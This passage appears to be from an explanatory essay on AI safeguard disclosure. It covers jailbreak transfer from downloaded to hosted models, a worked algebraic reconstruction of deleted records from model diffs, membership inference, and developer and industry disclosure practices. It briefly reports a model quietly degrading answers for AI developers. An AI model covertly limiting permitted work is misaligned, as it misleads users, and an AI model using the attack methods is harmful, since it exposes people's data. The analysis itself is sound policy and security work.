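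The attacker also needs the second model to be capable enough. Getting past a weak model's safeguards may yield only what a textbook contains. A published jailbreak adds little for a downloaded model, since anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Downloaded models may help attackers more as practice, because they allow the unlimited, private attempts that a hosted service prevents. Zou and colleagues' results on PaLM 2 show that attacks developed this way can work on a hosted model. But this practice doesn't prepare an attacker for a classifier that the developer has never released.

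### Recovering a deleted record

The closest technical parallel to patch diffing is in research on machine unlearning, the process of changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data. For example, a person might ask a company to delete their record. If someone can compare the model before and after the change, the deletion may expose the record it was meant to protect.

Comparing an average before and after a record is deleted can reveal the deleted value. If ten people's average pay is £41,000, and it falls to £40,000 after one person's record is deleted, that person earned £410,000 − £360,000 = £50,000.

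The same thing happens with a linear model, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a model predicts pay, in units of £10,000, from years of service. With four records the line is pay = −1 + 2.2 × years. After one deletion it is pay = 1 + 1 × years. Let θ be the old pair of numbers (−1, 2.2) and θ′ the new pair (1, 1). Write the deleted record as x = (1, years) and its pay as y. Then

XᵀX (θ − θ′) = x (y − xᵀθ′).

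Here XᵀX is a small table of totals for the original data: the number of records (4), the sum of the years (10) and the sum of their squares (30). The left side comes to

4 × (−2) + 10 × 1.2 = 4
10 × (−2) + 30 × 1.2 = 16.

The first result, 4, is how far the deleted pay lies above the new line. The second, 16, is that distance multiplied by the years of service, so the person had served 16 / 4 = 4 years. The new line predicts pay of 5 for four years, and adding the distance of 4 gives 9, or £90,000, so the attacker now has the whole record.

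A real attacker wouldn't know the totals, but could estimate them from public data about similar people. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* and recovered deleted records from linear regression models almost perfectly. They extended the attack to some other kinds of model by estimating how strongly the deleted record had influenced the model during training. The attack worked on tables of personal data and on images.

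*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker with a weaker kind of access, who already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The attacker gives the record to both versions of the model and compares how confident their predictions are. This often worked better than looking at one version alone. Returning only the model's final prediction, without a confidence score, was an effective defence.

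The near-perfect result doesn't carry over to large language models, because it depends on having the model's numbers from before and after the deletion, and on one deleted record being the only change. A new version of a large model usually reflects many changes at once, and chance in training would make two versions differ even with the same data. Some information can still leak. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, used a language model from before a deletion to guide the version after it, and in some tests this doubled their success at extracting the deleted text.

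The algebra for the linear model works equally well when a developer adds a record. If a developer retrained a simple linear classifier on one new jailbreak, someone with both versions could work out much about that example. In practice, outsiders can't do this because they don't have the numbers inside a hosted classifier, and because developers train on hundreds of generated variants, so the change reflects a mixture of them. Chen and colleagues' attack needs only a model's answers, but a chatbot's plain refusal reveals much less than a confidence score.

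### What AI developers publish

Developers already publish a fair amount about how their safeguards work in general. The papers on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers describe the training method, the computing requirements and the refusal rates, but Anthropic hasn't released the classifiers themselves. The second paper also describes, in general terms, a weakness in the first design. Anthropic had a better design by then, but a developer still using the old one would have had reason to replace it quickly.

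System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, usually report the results of safety tests without printing the most harmful prompts. Accounts of outside testing can be vaguer. OpenAI listed the kinds of changes that followed UK AISI's reports, but didn't say which report led to which change. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

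Developers can also share details privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement fits Swire's information-sharing square, because the details reach companies that may have the same weakness without reaching everyone else. But it leaves out other developers, including DeepSeek, whose model the PaperCut attacker used. Including more developers would protect more users but make leaks more likely.

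Outside researchers have no equally clear route. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. This sharing matters most for jailbreaks that work on several developers' models. If a researcher tells only one company, the others remain exposed, and attackers may learn of the flaw when that company's model starts behaving differently.

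### Secrecy and outside checks

The argument for secrecy is stronger for a hosted safeguard than for a software patch. Users don't need the details to protect themselves, and the developer can fix the flaw without announcing it. Other developers can get the details privately. Publishing the wording of a jailbreak on the day of the fix would mostly help people who want to try it on other systems.

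But secrecy also protects developers from criticism. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire added commercial interests to his model, since a company may keep a secret that would help its rivals. An AI developer may also want to hide how often its safeguards fail. Anthropic says its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who doesn't know the technique can't check that figure or tell whether a small change to the request would get past the classifier.

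Outsiders can find some problems just by using the model, as they did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Hidden safeguards are harder to notice. When Fable 5 gave AI developers less useful answers without notice, they could easily have mistaken the deliberate restriction for an ordinary error. Outsiders also have trouble counting false positives, because each person sees only their own blocked requests.

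Letting independent testers see the details privately would partly solve this problem. US government researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards before Anthropic restored access, so the 99% claim didn't rest on the company's word alone. However, the public then has to trust the testers, who may depend on the developer for access and may not be free to publish what they find.

Developers could also publish the date of each report, the date of the fix and the broad type of harm without describing any attack. Attackers would learn very little from these details, but outsiders could use the dates to calculate how long fixes take, as they already can for Chrome. Publishing the report date before the fix is ready is riskier, because attackers then know that a working jailbreak exists, so it would make sense to release both dates together after the fix.
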